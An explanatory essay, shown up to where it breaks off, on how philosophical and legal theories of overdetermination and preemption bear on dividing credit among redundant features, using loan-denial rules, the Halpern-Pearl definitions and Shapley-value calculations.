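# Overdetermination, preemption and dividing credit among redundant input features

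## Decisions with more than one sufficient reason

An outcome is overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough without the others. In preemption, one sufficient cause brings about the outcome, while a backup that would also have been enough is cut off or arrives too late. Philosophers and lawyers have debated both for decades, mostly using cases of fires, gunshots and poisonings. Both also arise in automated decisions, where a model turns facts about a person (its input features) into a score or verdict, and the person may want to know which facts were responsible. A common way to answer is a *feature attribution*, a method that gives each input feature a number for its share in a particular output. When several features were each enough for the output, it is not obvious what those numbers should be.

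### One denial, two faults

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debt is too high for their income or whose credit history is too short, and it turns down an applicant with both problems. Rules published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, require the bank to tell the applicant its principal reasons. The sample notice in the rules' *Appendix C to Part 1002* has one box for "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and another for "Limited credit experience", and the bank could reasonably tick both.

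The bank in the example is invented, but real lenders come fairly close to using a cutoff on debt. García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, analyzed more than 30 million US applications for home-purchase mortgages. Denial rates stay between 8 and 10 percent for debt-to-income ratios from 20 to 50 percent, jump by 15 to 17 percentage points at the 50 percent mark, and pass 80 percent once the ratio exceeds 60 percent. Because denial rates rise steeply rather than all at once, real lenders are somewhat more forgiving than the one in the example. Lenders may report up to four reasons for a denial, and García and Garriga treat the first as the primary driver. This is already a way of dividing credit, since it assigns all of it to one reason. Lenders cited debt in 42 percent of home-purchase denials in 2025, according to the National Community Reinvestment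 Coalition (NCRC, 2026).

To decide whether the debt or the short history caused the denial, courts would usually begin with the *but-for test*, under which a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which Krishnamurthi (2022) quotes in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, the US Supreme Court's method is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The bank would still refuse the loan if only the debt were paid off or if only the history were longer. By this test neither fault caused the denial, although an applicant with neither fault would have got the loan.

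*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real case of overdetermination, a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a man in the brain, the heart and the liver. The post-mortem found that each wound alone was enough to kill him. He would still have died if any one of the shots had not been fired, so none of them counts as a cause under the but-for test. Judges have found such conclusions absurd, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, and Anglo-American law holds each culpable party liable when each one's act was sufficient for the harm. The best known of several proposed repairs to the test counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm.

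Researchers who study neural networks face this problem too, because they often look for causes by disabling one component at a time. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) considers two neurons that each push a third almost to its maximum activation. Disabling either one barely changes the third's activation, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller grants that researchers had not yet found simultaneous redundancy of this strict kind in large language models, and that causes in a network more often add together, so that each has a measurable effect.

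Two faults in a loan application can have additive effects on a lender's score and still be redundant for its verdict. Suppose every applicant starts with 700 points, each fault subtracts 100, and the bank lends at 620 or above. An applicant with both faults has 500 points. Repairing either one raises the score to 600 but doesn't change the verdict, because 600 is still too low. Anyone explaining such a decision has to choose which output to explain, since whether the faults are redundant depends on that choice.

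### Changing the rule, the process and the data

Suppose the bank instead refuses only applicants who have both faults. The same applicant is still refused, but fixing either fault would now reverse the decision, so both faults pass the but-for test. The faults are *jointly sufficient*: together they are enough for refusal, and each is necessary. Under the original rule, each was *individually sufficient*. The bank has replaced an OR rule with an AND rule, so the applicant can now fix whichever fault is easier instead of having to fix both.

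Whether a decision has redundant causes depends on the applicant as well as the rule. An applicant refused under the OR rule with high debt and a long history has only one fault, and the but-for test identifies it. Approvals under the AND rule can have redundant causes, though its denials do not. An applicant with low debt and a long history would still get the loan if only one of these changed, so each is enough for approval.

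The bank could instead go back to the OR rule and apply it in stages. Software checks debt first and refuses anyone who fails, without reading the credit history. Most people would say that this applicant was refused because of the debt and that the short history had nothing to do with it. But the debt is not a cause under the but-for test, because with lower debt the applicant would still have been refused for the short history.

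| How the bank decides | Repair debt only | Repair history only | Repair both | Causes by the but-for test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR rule | refused | refused | approved | neither |
| AND rule | approved | approved | approved | both |
| Staged review, debt first | refused | refused | approved | neither |

The OR rule and the staged review give identical results for every possible applicant, so a method cannot tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone. It also needs some record of the process. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with its running example, a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. The bank never checked her credit, yet SHAP, a popular family of attribution methods, tends to split responsibility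 roughly evenly between her gender and her credit.

In the US, the reasons a creditor gives for denying credit must reflect how it made the decision. Some creditors combine a scoring model with a human assessment. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on denial notices, these creditors must take their reasons from the component that the applicant failed. If the applicant failed only on the score, the reasons must relate to the factors in the score. More generally, the reasons must describe factors the creditor "actually considered or scored", which seems to rule out citing a credit history that no one opened.

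The last variation keeps the rule and changes the data. Suppose an applicant's only fault is debt, and the bank's file records the debt-to-income ratio in two columns, once as a decimal and once as a percentage. The bank refuses the loan if either column is over the limit. Lowering only one column below the limit would not change the refusal, so neither column is a but-for cause of it. Reducing the debt itself enough would bring both columns under the limit and the bank would approve the loan, so the debt is a but-for cause of the refusal.

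This example also shows why it can be difficult to change one thing at a time. No applicant could have a ratio of 0.30 in one column and 55 percent in the other. Krishnamurthi raises a similar complaint about *Bostock*, where the Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. Changing the employee's sex in this comparison also changes their orientation from gay to heterosexual. When features are tied together, someone has to decide which to hold fixed.

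### Redundancy in the rule and redundancy in the data

People use "redundant" for two different properties of features, which the variations above separate. Features are redundant *in the decision rule* when each is sufficient for the outcome. They are redundant *in the data* when you can infer each from the other.

In the original bank example, the rule can be redundant even if the data isn't. Suppose that out of 100 applicants, 40 have high debt, 50 have a short history and 20 have both. Half of the high-debt applicants have a short history, the same proportion as in the whole group, so knowing someone's debt doesn't help predict their history. The bank still refuses 20 people for whom either problem alone would have been enough.

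Conversely, input features can duplicate each other without giving a decision more than one sufficient reason. If the bank refuses only when both debt columns are over the limit, each column is necessary for the refusal even though the two carry the same information, and bringing either one within the limit would reverse the decision. If the bank consults only the decimal and ignores the percentage, the file still contains a duplicate, but the decision has a single sufficient reason. Redundancy in the data and redundancy in the rule can also occur together, as they did when either column was enough for a refusal.

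Information theory has a version of this distinction. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, separate "mechanistic redundancy", which comes from the rule that combines the inputs, from "source redundancy", which is already present in the inputs. Their demonstration uses an AND gate fed by two independent fair coin flips. A 0 on either input makes the output 0, so the inputs share information about the output even though neither carries information about the other. Together they supply about 0.811 bits about the output (a bit is the information needed to settle a fair yes-or-no question). Each alone supplies 0.311 bits, all of it redundant by their measure. An OR gate is an AND gate with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so the same figures hold for the original bank if each fault is as likely to be present as absent. These figures are averages over every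 possible applicant, so an AND gate can score as redundant even though each fault is necessary when both are present.

Harder and colleagues do not define the two terms rigorously, because in some of their examples they cannot tell the two kinds of redundancy apart. When they sum two dice that always land alike, the correlation between the dice masks any redundancy that the addition would have produced. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a recent review, describes a formal obstacle to a measure that some researchers want, one that gives the same answer whenever two outputs differ only by a relabeling of their values. Such a measure cannot detect mechanistic redundancy, since different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities up to relabeling. This matters little in practice for a bank, which can inspect its own lending rule directly. Only an outsider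 with nothing but past decisions would have to infer the rule from statistics.

### What an attribution divides

A denial notice can list both faults without weighing them. But a real model may use hundreds of features, and the CFPB commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so the lender has to rank the features. Feature attributions provide a ranking by assigning each one a number.

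The numbers only make sense relative to a *reference case* (also called a baseline or background), the input or population with which the method compares the applicant. How much high debt contributed, for example, depends on what it is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, finds that every additive method has a reference, whether or not its users state it. The reference may be an input of all zeros, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

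If 1 stands for a refusal and 0 for an approval, the outputs for the applicant and for someone with neither fault differ by 1. Many methods obey a requirement called *efficiency*, under which the attributions must add up exactly to this gap. (*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which applies one such method to credit decisions, calls the requirement completeness.) The size of the gap depends on the reference used for comparison. If the reference is the 100 applicants above, 70 of whom the bank refuses, the average output is 0.7 and the gap is only 0.3. If the reference is a single person with high debt and a long history, whom the bank also refuses, the attributions must add up to zero, even though the bank refused the applicant.

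Lenders have considerable freedom in choosing what to compare a declined application with. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses an acceptable application, and notes that common practice sets its values at or near the best possible, though a median might be more reasonable. The CFPB commentary permits comparison with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants. This choice can affect the attributions more than quite serious modeling errors do. In the simulations of *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), changing the reference changed the attributions more than replacing the fitted model with the true one did. One simulated applicant used 53 percent of their available revolving credit, which truly counted against them. But when the reference was a set of passing applicants whose average use was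 also 53 percent, the attribution for revolving credit was close to zero (−0.07 on a log-odds scale).

Choosing a reference does not determine how to divide credit between the faults. With the faultless person as the reference, the gap to be divided is 1. Under the OR rule, removing either fault from the applicant changes nothing, so the but-for effects are 0 and 0. Adding either fault to the faultless person causes a refusal, so those effects are 1 and 1. Under the AND rule, removal gives 1 and 1, and addition gives 0 and 0. Because none of these pairs sums to 1, a method that must satisfy efficiency needs a further principle for dividing the gap. Shapley values, for example, average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.

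An obvious principle is that faults playing the same part in a rule should get equal credit, so each gets half. The same principle gives each fault half under the AND rule, although an applicant has to repair both faults under the first rule and only one under the AND rule. In the staged review, an even split gives half the credit to a credit history that no one read. Once someone has chosen a method and a reference, each feature's credit can be calculated, but whether the split is right depends on what it is for. An applicant who wants to know what the bank did may need different numbers from one who wants to know what to fix.

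## How philosophers decide whether a redundant factor is a cause

Before dividing credit between two faults, one can ask whether each caused the refusal at all. Philosophers have studied this question mostly through two stories. In the first, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. This is symmetric overdetermination, as in the London siege. In the second, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's rock, which was just as well aimed, passes through the space where the bottle had been. This is preemption, and Billy's throw is the backup.

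The but-for test implies that neither gunman caused the death and that neither child caused the shattering. The second result is plainly wrong, because Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. People are less sure what to say about the gunmen, so David Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, set symmetric cases aside as poor tests of a theory. He thought one could call each factor a cause or neither, but could not single one out. Philosophers have designed most of their theories to fit the case of Suzy and Billy, so what those theories imply about the gunmen is often a side effect.

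### Chains of dependence

In 1973 Lewis proposed an analysis that most later theories either extend or attack. He said that an event depends on each of its but-for causes. To allow for backups, he defined causation as a chain of such dependences. Suzy's throw can cause the shattering even if the shattering does not depend on it directly, as long as the shattering depends on some intermediate event that depends on the throw.

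Chains of dependence work well for *early preemption*, in which the backup process stops before the main process has finished. The bank's staged review is an example, since no one opens the credit history after a failed debt check. Suppose Billy is about to throw, sees that Suzy has already thrown, and puts his rock down. If she hadn't thrown, he would have, so the shattering does not depend on her throw. But if Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air just after Billy gave up, nothing would have hit the bottle. The shattering depends on the rock's flight and the flight depends on the throw, so the throw is a cause.

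This reasoning depends on what "if it had vanished" means. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), uses a rule that changes the world at that moment just enough to remove the event, keeps everything else at that moment as it was, and lets the laws of nature run forward from there. This blocks the backward argument that the rock would be missing only if Suzy had never thrown it, in which case Billy would not have given up and the bottle would have shattered anyway.

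In the original story, both children throw, and Billy's rock fails to break the bottle only because the bottle has already broken. This is *late preemption*. If you remove Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, Billy's is still on its way, so the shattering does not depend on any stage of the flight, and there is no intermediate event from which to build a chain of dependence. Jovanović (2025) writes in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* that Lewis gave up his original analysis because this problem seemed unsolvable.

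### Describing the outcome more finely

One reply is that without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later, and that this would have been a different shattering. The actual shattering would then depend on her throw.

The philosopher Martin Bunzl used a similar idea to argue that true overdetermination is impossible. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) reconstructs his argument with two rocks that hit a window together. Each rock affects exactly how the glass breaks, so each is necessary for that exact breakage. On this view, the supposed overdetermination is ordinary joint causation described too coarsely. Bunzl could likewise say that each gunman was necessary for a death with two wounds.

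Lewis had two objections to this strategy. We normally allow that the same event could have happened a little later or a little differently, so it is odd to deny this only to save a theory of causation. The strategy also counts far too many things as causes. If poison acts more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of the death that actually occurred. Even Billy's rock has a tiny gravitational effect on Suzy's, so it slightly changes how the bottle breaks. Schaffer adds that some cases of overdetermination have no finer detail to appeal to, such as two wizards whose spells each turn a prince into a frog at midnight.

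A loan refusal resembles the spells more than the rocks. In the earlier points-score example, the score depends on both faults, as Bunzl would expect, but the refusal does not depend on either one.

Lewis's last theory keeps the finer detail but no longer treats every small difference as a different event. One event *influences* another if the first could have gone in a substantial range of slightly different ways, at least some of which would have changed whether, when or how the second occurred. One event causes another if a chain of influence connects them. The bottle would have shattered differently if Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at its neck, while the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Influence comes in degrees, so Lewis can say that Suzy's throw is much more of a cause than Billy's without claiming that Billy's had no effect.

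The theory also covers what Lewis calls *trumping*, a kind of preemption in which nothing interrupts the backup. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" to troops who always obey the higher rank. The troops hear both orders and advance. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing, so only the major's order influences what they do.

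In Hall's objection, which he credits to Stephen Yablo, Billy has a "Smart Rock" with sensors, a computer and its own propulsion. It is programmed to ensure that the bottle shatters exactly how and when it actually does. Suzy's throw is just right, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Had her throw differed in any way, the Smart Rock would have intervened and produced the same result. Suzy still breaks the bottle, yet no change to her throw, or to any stage of her rock's flight, would alter the shattering. Jovanović considers this a better counterexample than one from Schaffer, because it contains no step-by-step influence that Lewis could use to connect the throw to the shattering.

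The Smart Rock is fanciful, but the bank's OR rule is just as insensitive to a change in only one of an applicant's two faults. With the gunmen, by contrast, changing either bullet's path would change how the victim died. Schaffer points out that Lewis's last theory, which analyzes causation as influence, counts each overdetermining factor as a cause for this sort of reason. A bare refusal can't vary in how it happens, so neither fault would be a cause of it on that theory.

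### Production and dependence

Hall thinks "cause" covers two relations. *Dependence* is the but-for relation between separate events. *Production* is what we mean when we say that one event brings about or generates another, and it is harder to define. Hall ties it to three principles. It is transitive, so if A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C. It is local, in that an unbroken sequence of events connects cause and effect. It is also intrinsic, in that whether one event produces another depends on the process between them and the laws of nature, not on what else happens nearby.

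Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it. An unbroken path leads from her hand to the bottle, and the same path would obviously have been causal if Billy had stayed at home. Hall also describes a case of dependence without production, in which Suzy and Billy are adults in a war. Suzy is flying a bomber, and hundreds of miles away Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's action, but no physical process connects him to Suzy's plane or its target, so he did not help produce the bombing.

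If production is intrinsic, each gunman seems to produce the death, since each bullet does what it would have done alone. Yet the death depends on neither shot. People may hesitate over the gunmen because some are thinking about production and others about dependence. Like Hall, *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* distinguishes two concepts. It argues that both are at play in this literature and takes no position on which is the right target. Kistler's (2025) survey in *Metaphysics of Causation* concludes that none of the main approaches gives a complete reductive analysis of causation, though some help to distinguish several useful concepts.

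You can test an automated decision for dependence by changing the inputs and running the model again, but to test for production you need a record of the process, as in the staged review.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

A different tradition starts from sufficiency. Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") repairs the but-for test by counting a factor as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The first gunman's shot and background conditions such as a clear line of fire are enough for the death without the second gunman. The background conditions alone are not enough, so the first shot is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second shot a cause.

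The philosopher J. L. Mackie also used sufficient sets but reached the opposite result. In the version that Schaffer attributes to him, a cause must belong to every minimal sufficient set that actually occurs, not just to one. Each gunman's shot forms such a set with its background conditions, and that set does not include the other shot. Neither shot is therefore a cause by itself, and only the two together are.

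The bottle case is harder for theories of this kind. Lewis complained that the simplest of them treat a backup as a cause, since Billy's throw also belongs to a minimal set of conditions that was enough for the shattering. A defender can fairly answer that Billy's throw would have been enough only if the bottle had still been standing when his rock arrived, and it was not. But this answer relies on a fact about what happened between the throws and the shattering, which a theory that mentions only the throws and the outcome cannot include.

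### Structural equations and the bottle

Structural equations can include such facts. They describe a situation with variables, and an equation gives each variable's value in terms of the others. Variables that nothing in the model explains, such as whether Suzy decides to throw, get their values from outside. To find what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with the new value and recompute the variables that depend on it. The variables it depends on keep their values, which rules out the backward reasoning about Suzy's missing rock.

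The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define causation in 2001 and updated their definition in 2005. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) proposed a simpler version. All three versions apply the but-for test while holding selected other variables fixed, but they differ in which values those variables may take.

A first attempt at the bottle might use three variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: ST for whether Suzy throws, BT for whether Billy throws, and BS for whether the bottle shatters. The equation is BS = ST or BT. This is the same OR rule that describes the gunmen, so it cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl add SH for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and BH for whether Billy's does:

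- SH = ST. Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- BH = BT and not SH. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit.
- BS = SH or BH. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

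In the second row Billy's rock takes over, which is why the but-for test fails. But in the actual situation Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If you hold BH at its actual value of 0 and then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, as in the third row. This makes Suzy's throw a cause. Here BH is the *witness*, the variable that stays at its actual value to test which route was active. (Halpern uses the word for the whole test, including the values involved.)

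No witness makes Billy's throw a cause. Without his throw, Suzy still throws and her rock still hits, so the bottle shatters whichever other variables you hold at their actual values.

The 2015 definition has three conditions. First, the candidate cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, there must be some set of variables, possibly empty, such that if you hold them at their actual values and change the candidate, the outcome no longer occurs. Third, no smaller part of the candidate can pass the same test. When the set is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause by this definition.

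The two earlier definitions also let you set other variables to values they didn't actually have. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw if you suppose that Billy never threw, and on Billy's if you suppose that Suzy never threw. To exclude Billy's throw, Halpern and Pearl also required a cause to remain enough for the effect even after variables such as BH are returned to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle stays whole when he throws, Suzy doesn't, and BH is back at 0.

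### The two shots

Let A and B stand for the two shots and D for the death, with D = A or B. The earlier definitions let you suppose that the second gunman did not fire. The death then depends on the first shot, so the first shot is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second shot is also a cause. These verdicts agree with Wright's NESS test. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, states conditions under which a version of that test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition, and they hold in all the examples that he and Pearl had considered.

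When you test whether A is a cause, the 2015 definition keeps B at its actual value of 1, so you can't suppose that the second gunman held his fire. The man still dies if you change A alone or B alone. Changing both saves him, and no smaller change would, so the pair of shots is a cause and each shot is only *part of a cause*. If both bullets had been necessary, as under an AND rule, each shot would have been a cause by itself. The 2015 definition therefore treats the bank's OR and AND rules differently, while the earlier definitions make each fault a cause under both.

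Halpern presents each result as arguably an advantage, since it is natural to call each shot a cause but also useful to distinguish factors that are each enough from factors that are enough only together. His stronger argument for the change comes from elections. Suppose that A beats B by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate with no votes is added to the ballot, the earlier definitions make the two people who voted for B causes of A's victory. Those definitions let us imagine eight of A's supporters switching to the third candidate, after which B's two voters could make A lose by switching too. The 2015 definition does not allow such imaginary switches. Instead, it counts any eight of A's 17 voters together as a cause, since eight is the fewest who could have made A lose by voting for B. The degree of responsibility turns such counts into a graded score.

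Still, the equations cannot settle every case that has the form of the two shots. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Either one alone would have been enough for the man to survive, so the equation is the same as for the two gunmen. Yet most people would deny that the antidote caused his survival. Under the earlier definitions it is a cause, and under the 2015 definition it is part of one. In both papers, Halpern responds by adding information about what is normal. Testing whether the antidote was a cause requires imagining that the coffee was poisoned, and he discounts tests that depend on such abnormal situations. This is a substantial concession, because two decisions with identical logic may then have different causes.

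Whether a factor counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern's example of symmetric overdetermination is a forest fire for which lightning and a dropped match were each enough. Suppose the model has three variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. Since both were present, the first two variables are 0. If you hold them at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a full cause, and so does the match by the same reasoning. If the model includes only the second of these three variables, the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one.

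Halpern defends these results by arguing that a modeler who includes a variable for the mechanism must care about the mechanism. That seems reasonable for someone deciding what to ask, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know why a bank refused them, because the bank could choose variables that leave one fault out of the explanation. The modeler should have to show that the variables match real steps in the decision.

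Whether a factor counts as a cause can even depend on which values a variable is allowed to take. In an example from Dyrkolbotn's *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose is a but-for cause and the 2015 definition excludes Jane. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob would still have died had she alone changed her mind, because Jane's half would have completed the lethal dose. Saving him would then require both women to act differently, so Jane is part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that the importance of what Jane did should not depend on what Julie might have done instead, and he would count Jane as a contributor in both cases. The same problem arises with numerical features such as debt, where someone has to decide how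 much the value could have differed.

### Singly, jointly or neither

Schaffer argues that each overdetermining factor is individually a cause. He calls this *individualism* and contrasts it with *collectivism*, the view that only the combination is a cause. His example is two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same instant.

He first points out that each throw has the features we expect of a cause. If you know that one rock is on its way, you can predict that the window will break, and mentioning that rock explains why it broke. Throwing it harder would have broken the window more violently. Each vandal is also to blame. D. H. Mellor, a collectivist, objected that a cause must make its effect more likely, which neither rock does when the other has already made the breakage certain. But preemption shows that causes need not do this. A weak thrower's attempt may lower the chance that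 the window breaks, by stopping a strong thrower from trying, and still be what breaks it.

Schaffer's best argument is probably the one from preemption. He says that Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering, and Billy's is not, because only the process from her throw ran to completion. In the vandals' case, both processes run to completion. If a complete process is enough to make Suzy's throw a cause despite the backup, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for each vandal's act.

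Schaffer also asks collectivists what each rock does individually. If it does nothing, it is mysterious how two rocks can break a window. If it contributes some force to the breakage, that force is enough to break the window without help, so it is strange to deny that the rock is a cause. Finally, he notes that intuitions vary with the description. People tend to think of "nine riflemen" as nine causes and of "one firing squad" as one. He thinks individualists can explain this better, since describing the riflemen as a squad makes their separate contributions irrelevant to the conversation, though those contributions are still real.

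These arguments are persuasive for rocks, but some of them are weaker when the effect is the output of a rule. Knowing that an applicant has high debt still lets you predict and explain a refusal under the OR rule. But increasing the debt would not make the refusal any more severe, and a program that evaluates the whole rule in one operation may have no separate processes to trace. The collectivist answer is also more useful to the applicant, since it identifies exactly what would have to change.

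In some of these cases, there may be no fact about whether the redundant factor is a cause. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one thing caused another, and that accepting this allows new ways of thinking about symmetric overdetermination. Such indeterminacy would fit Lewis's reluctance to rule on these cases, although experiments may show that ordinary people agree about them more than philosophers do.

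### Causation without removing the cause

Most of these theories test a cause by imagining it absent and, where necessary, changing something else or holding it fixed. The method that gives the right answer for Suzy can give the wrong one in other cases. In a case devised by Hall and discussed by Halpern, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin farther on, so the train arrives either way. Yet if the model has a variable for each track, you can hold fixed the fact that the train did not take the left one and then undo the flip. The train now has no route and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern again appeals to normality, because it is abnormal for a train not to go left when the switch points left.

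A recent alternative tests a candidate cause by adding it instead of removing it. You keep the equations but delete enough information about what happened that they no longer determine whether the effect occurs. You then put the candidate back. It is a cause if the effect now follows, and still follows when you fix any of the other variables at their actual values.

In the gunmen case, if we remove everything except the rule that either shot is enough for death, we can't tell whether the man dies. Adding either shot alone guarantees his death, so each shot is a cause. This gives Schaffer's answer without imagining that either man held his fire. In the bottle case, adding Suzy's throw guarantees the shattering, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because adding it doesn't guarantee the shattering once we hold fixed the fact that his rock did not hit. It seems to at first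 only because his rock will hit if hers does not.

The engineer's flip fails the test at an earlier stage. The train arrives whichever way the switch points, so the equations imply that it arrives even if we delete every fact about what happened. This leaves no uncertainty about the arrival for the flip to resolve. Some other switch cases do pass this test, and excluding them requires a further condition that a cause must make at least a weak kind of difference.

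## How Shapley values divide credit among sufficient features

The alternative test at the end of the previous section adds a candidate cause to a situation and checks whether the effect follows. Shapley values are also calculated by adding factors, but in every possible order, and the results are averaged to give each factor a share of the outcome instead of a yes or no. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a feature attribution, the players are features, such as an applicant's high debt and short credit history, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's output and the reference output.

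### The formula and its axioms

To calculate Shapley values, you need a *coalition value* v(S) for every subset S of the features. This is the model's output when you keep the features in S and treat the rest as absent. You start with no features, add them one at a time, and credit each with the resulting change in v. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

The change depends only on which features came earlier, not on their sequence, so many orders give the same result. Grouping them gives the usual formula for n features:

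φ(i) = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and s is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the difference that adding i to S makes.

Shapley proved that only this method satisfies four axioms. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, apply them to the predictions of a model:

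- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole gap, as described earlier.
- *Symmetry*: two features get equal shares if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect.
- *Null player*: a feature gets nothing if adding it never changes the coalition value.
- *Additivity*: if you add two games together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the null player axiom. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, also find it harder to defend, because the two games being added may depend on each other. Without additivity, a method could satisfy the other three axioms by giving null players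 nothing and splitting the gap equally among all the other features, however much each contributed.

### Equal scores under opposite rules

Let the reference case be a person with neither fault, whom the bank approves. The applicant has both. Under the OR rule, the coalition value is 0 with no faults and 1 with either fault or both. Under the AND rule, it is 1 only with both. There are two orders to consider:

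| Order of adding the faults | OR: debt | OR: history | AND: debt | AND: history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, then history | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| History, then debt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The fault that arrives first triggers the refusal under the OR rule, while the one that arrives second triggers it under the AND rule, and in each case the other fault changes nothing. Each fault comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2 under both rules. An applicant can't tell from these scores whether both faults were necessary for the refusal or either alone was enough.

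As the first section noted, an equal split gives each fault half under both rules, so any method that obeys efficiency and symmetry must produce these scores, whether or not it obeys additivity. To get different scores from these coalition values, you have to give up symmetry or efficiency. A later section considers methods that give up efficiency.

The problem also disappears if you explain a score instead of a verdict. In the earlier example where each fault subtracts 100 points, each fault gets −100 whatever the order. The cutoff alone makes the two faults redundant, and it also makes Shapley values harder to calculate. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) study models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. If the features are independent and each has a small fixed set of possible values, an efficient algorithm can find exact Shapley values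 for the total. If the verdict depends on whether the total passes a cutoff, the same problem is #P-complete, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. It stays manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, as they might be on a simple points card. Otherwise, one can estimate the average from a random sample of orders, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do. Listing every order soon becomes impractical, since ten features have 3,628,800 of them.

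### Comparing the applicant with a population

Attribution tools often use a population as the reference instead of a single person. The coalition value is then the average output when you fix the features in S at the applicant's values and draw the remaining features from the population. Here the features are independent. The next section discusses correlated features, where there is more than one way to draw the remaining features.

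Štrumbelj and Kononenko work through an OR rule where both inputs are 1 and each input in the reference population is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the bank example, this means that each person in the reference population has a 1/2 chance of having each fault, independently of the other. With no features known, the chance of refusal is 3/4. Learning that the applicant has either fault raises it to 1, and learning about the other adds nothing. Each fault therefore gets 1/4 when it is learned first and 0 when it is learned second, an average of 1/8. Earlier methods that hide one feature at a time would rate both inputs as irrelevant, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider plainly incorrect.

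Under the AND rule, the chance of refusal starts at 1/4, rises to 1/2 with the first fault and reaches 1 with the second. Each fault gets 1/4 in one order and 1/2 in the other, an average of 3/8. The two rules now give different scores because refusals are more common under the OR rule. Knowing about this applicant's faults therefore raises the chance of refusal by only 1/4 under the OR rule, compared with 3/4 under the AND rule, and the two faults split that increase.

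Additivity provides another way to get these numbers. A feature's score against a population is the average of its scores against each member. Consider again the 100 applicants from the first section, of whom 30 have neither fault, 20 have only high debt, 30 have only a short history and 20 have both:

- **OR rule.** The bank approves only the 30 people with neither fault, so only they differ from the applicant in outcome. Against each of them, each fault gets 1/2. Averaged over all 100 people, this comes to 0.15 for each fault.
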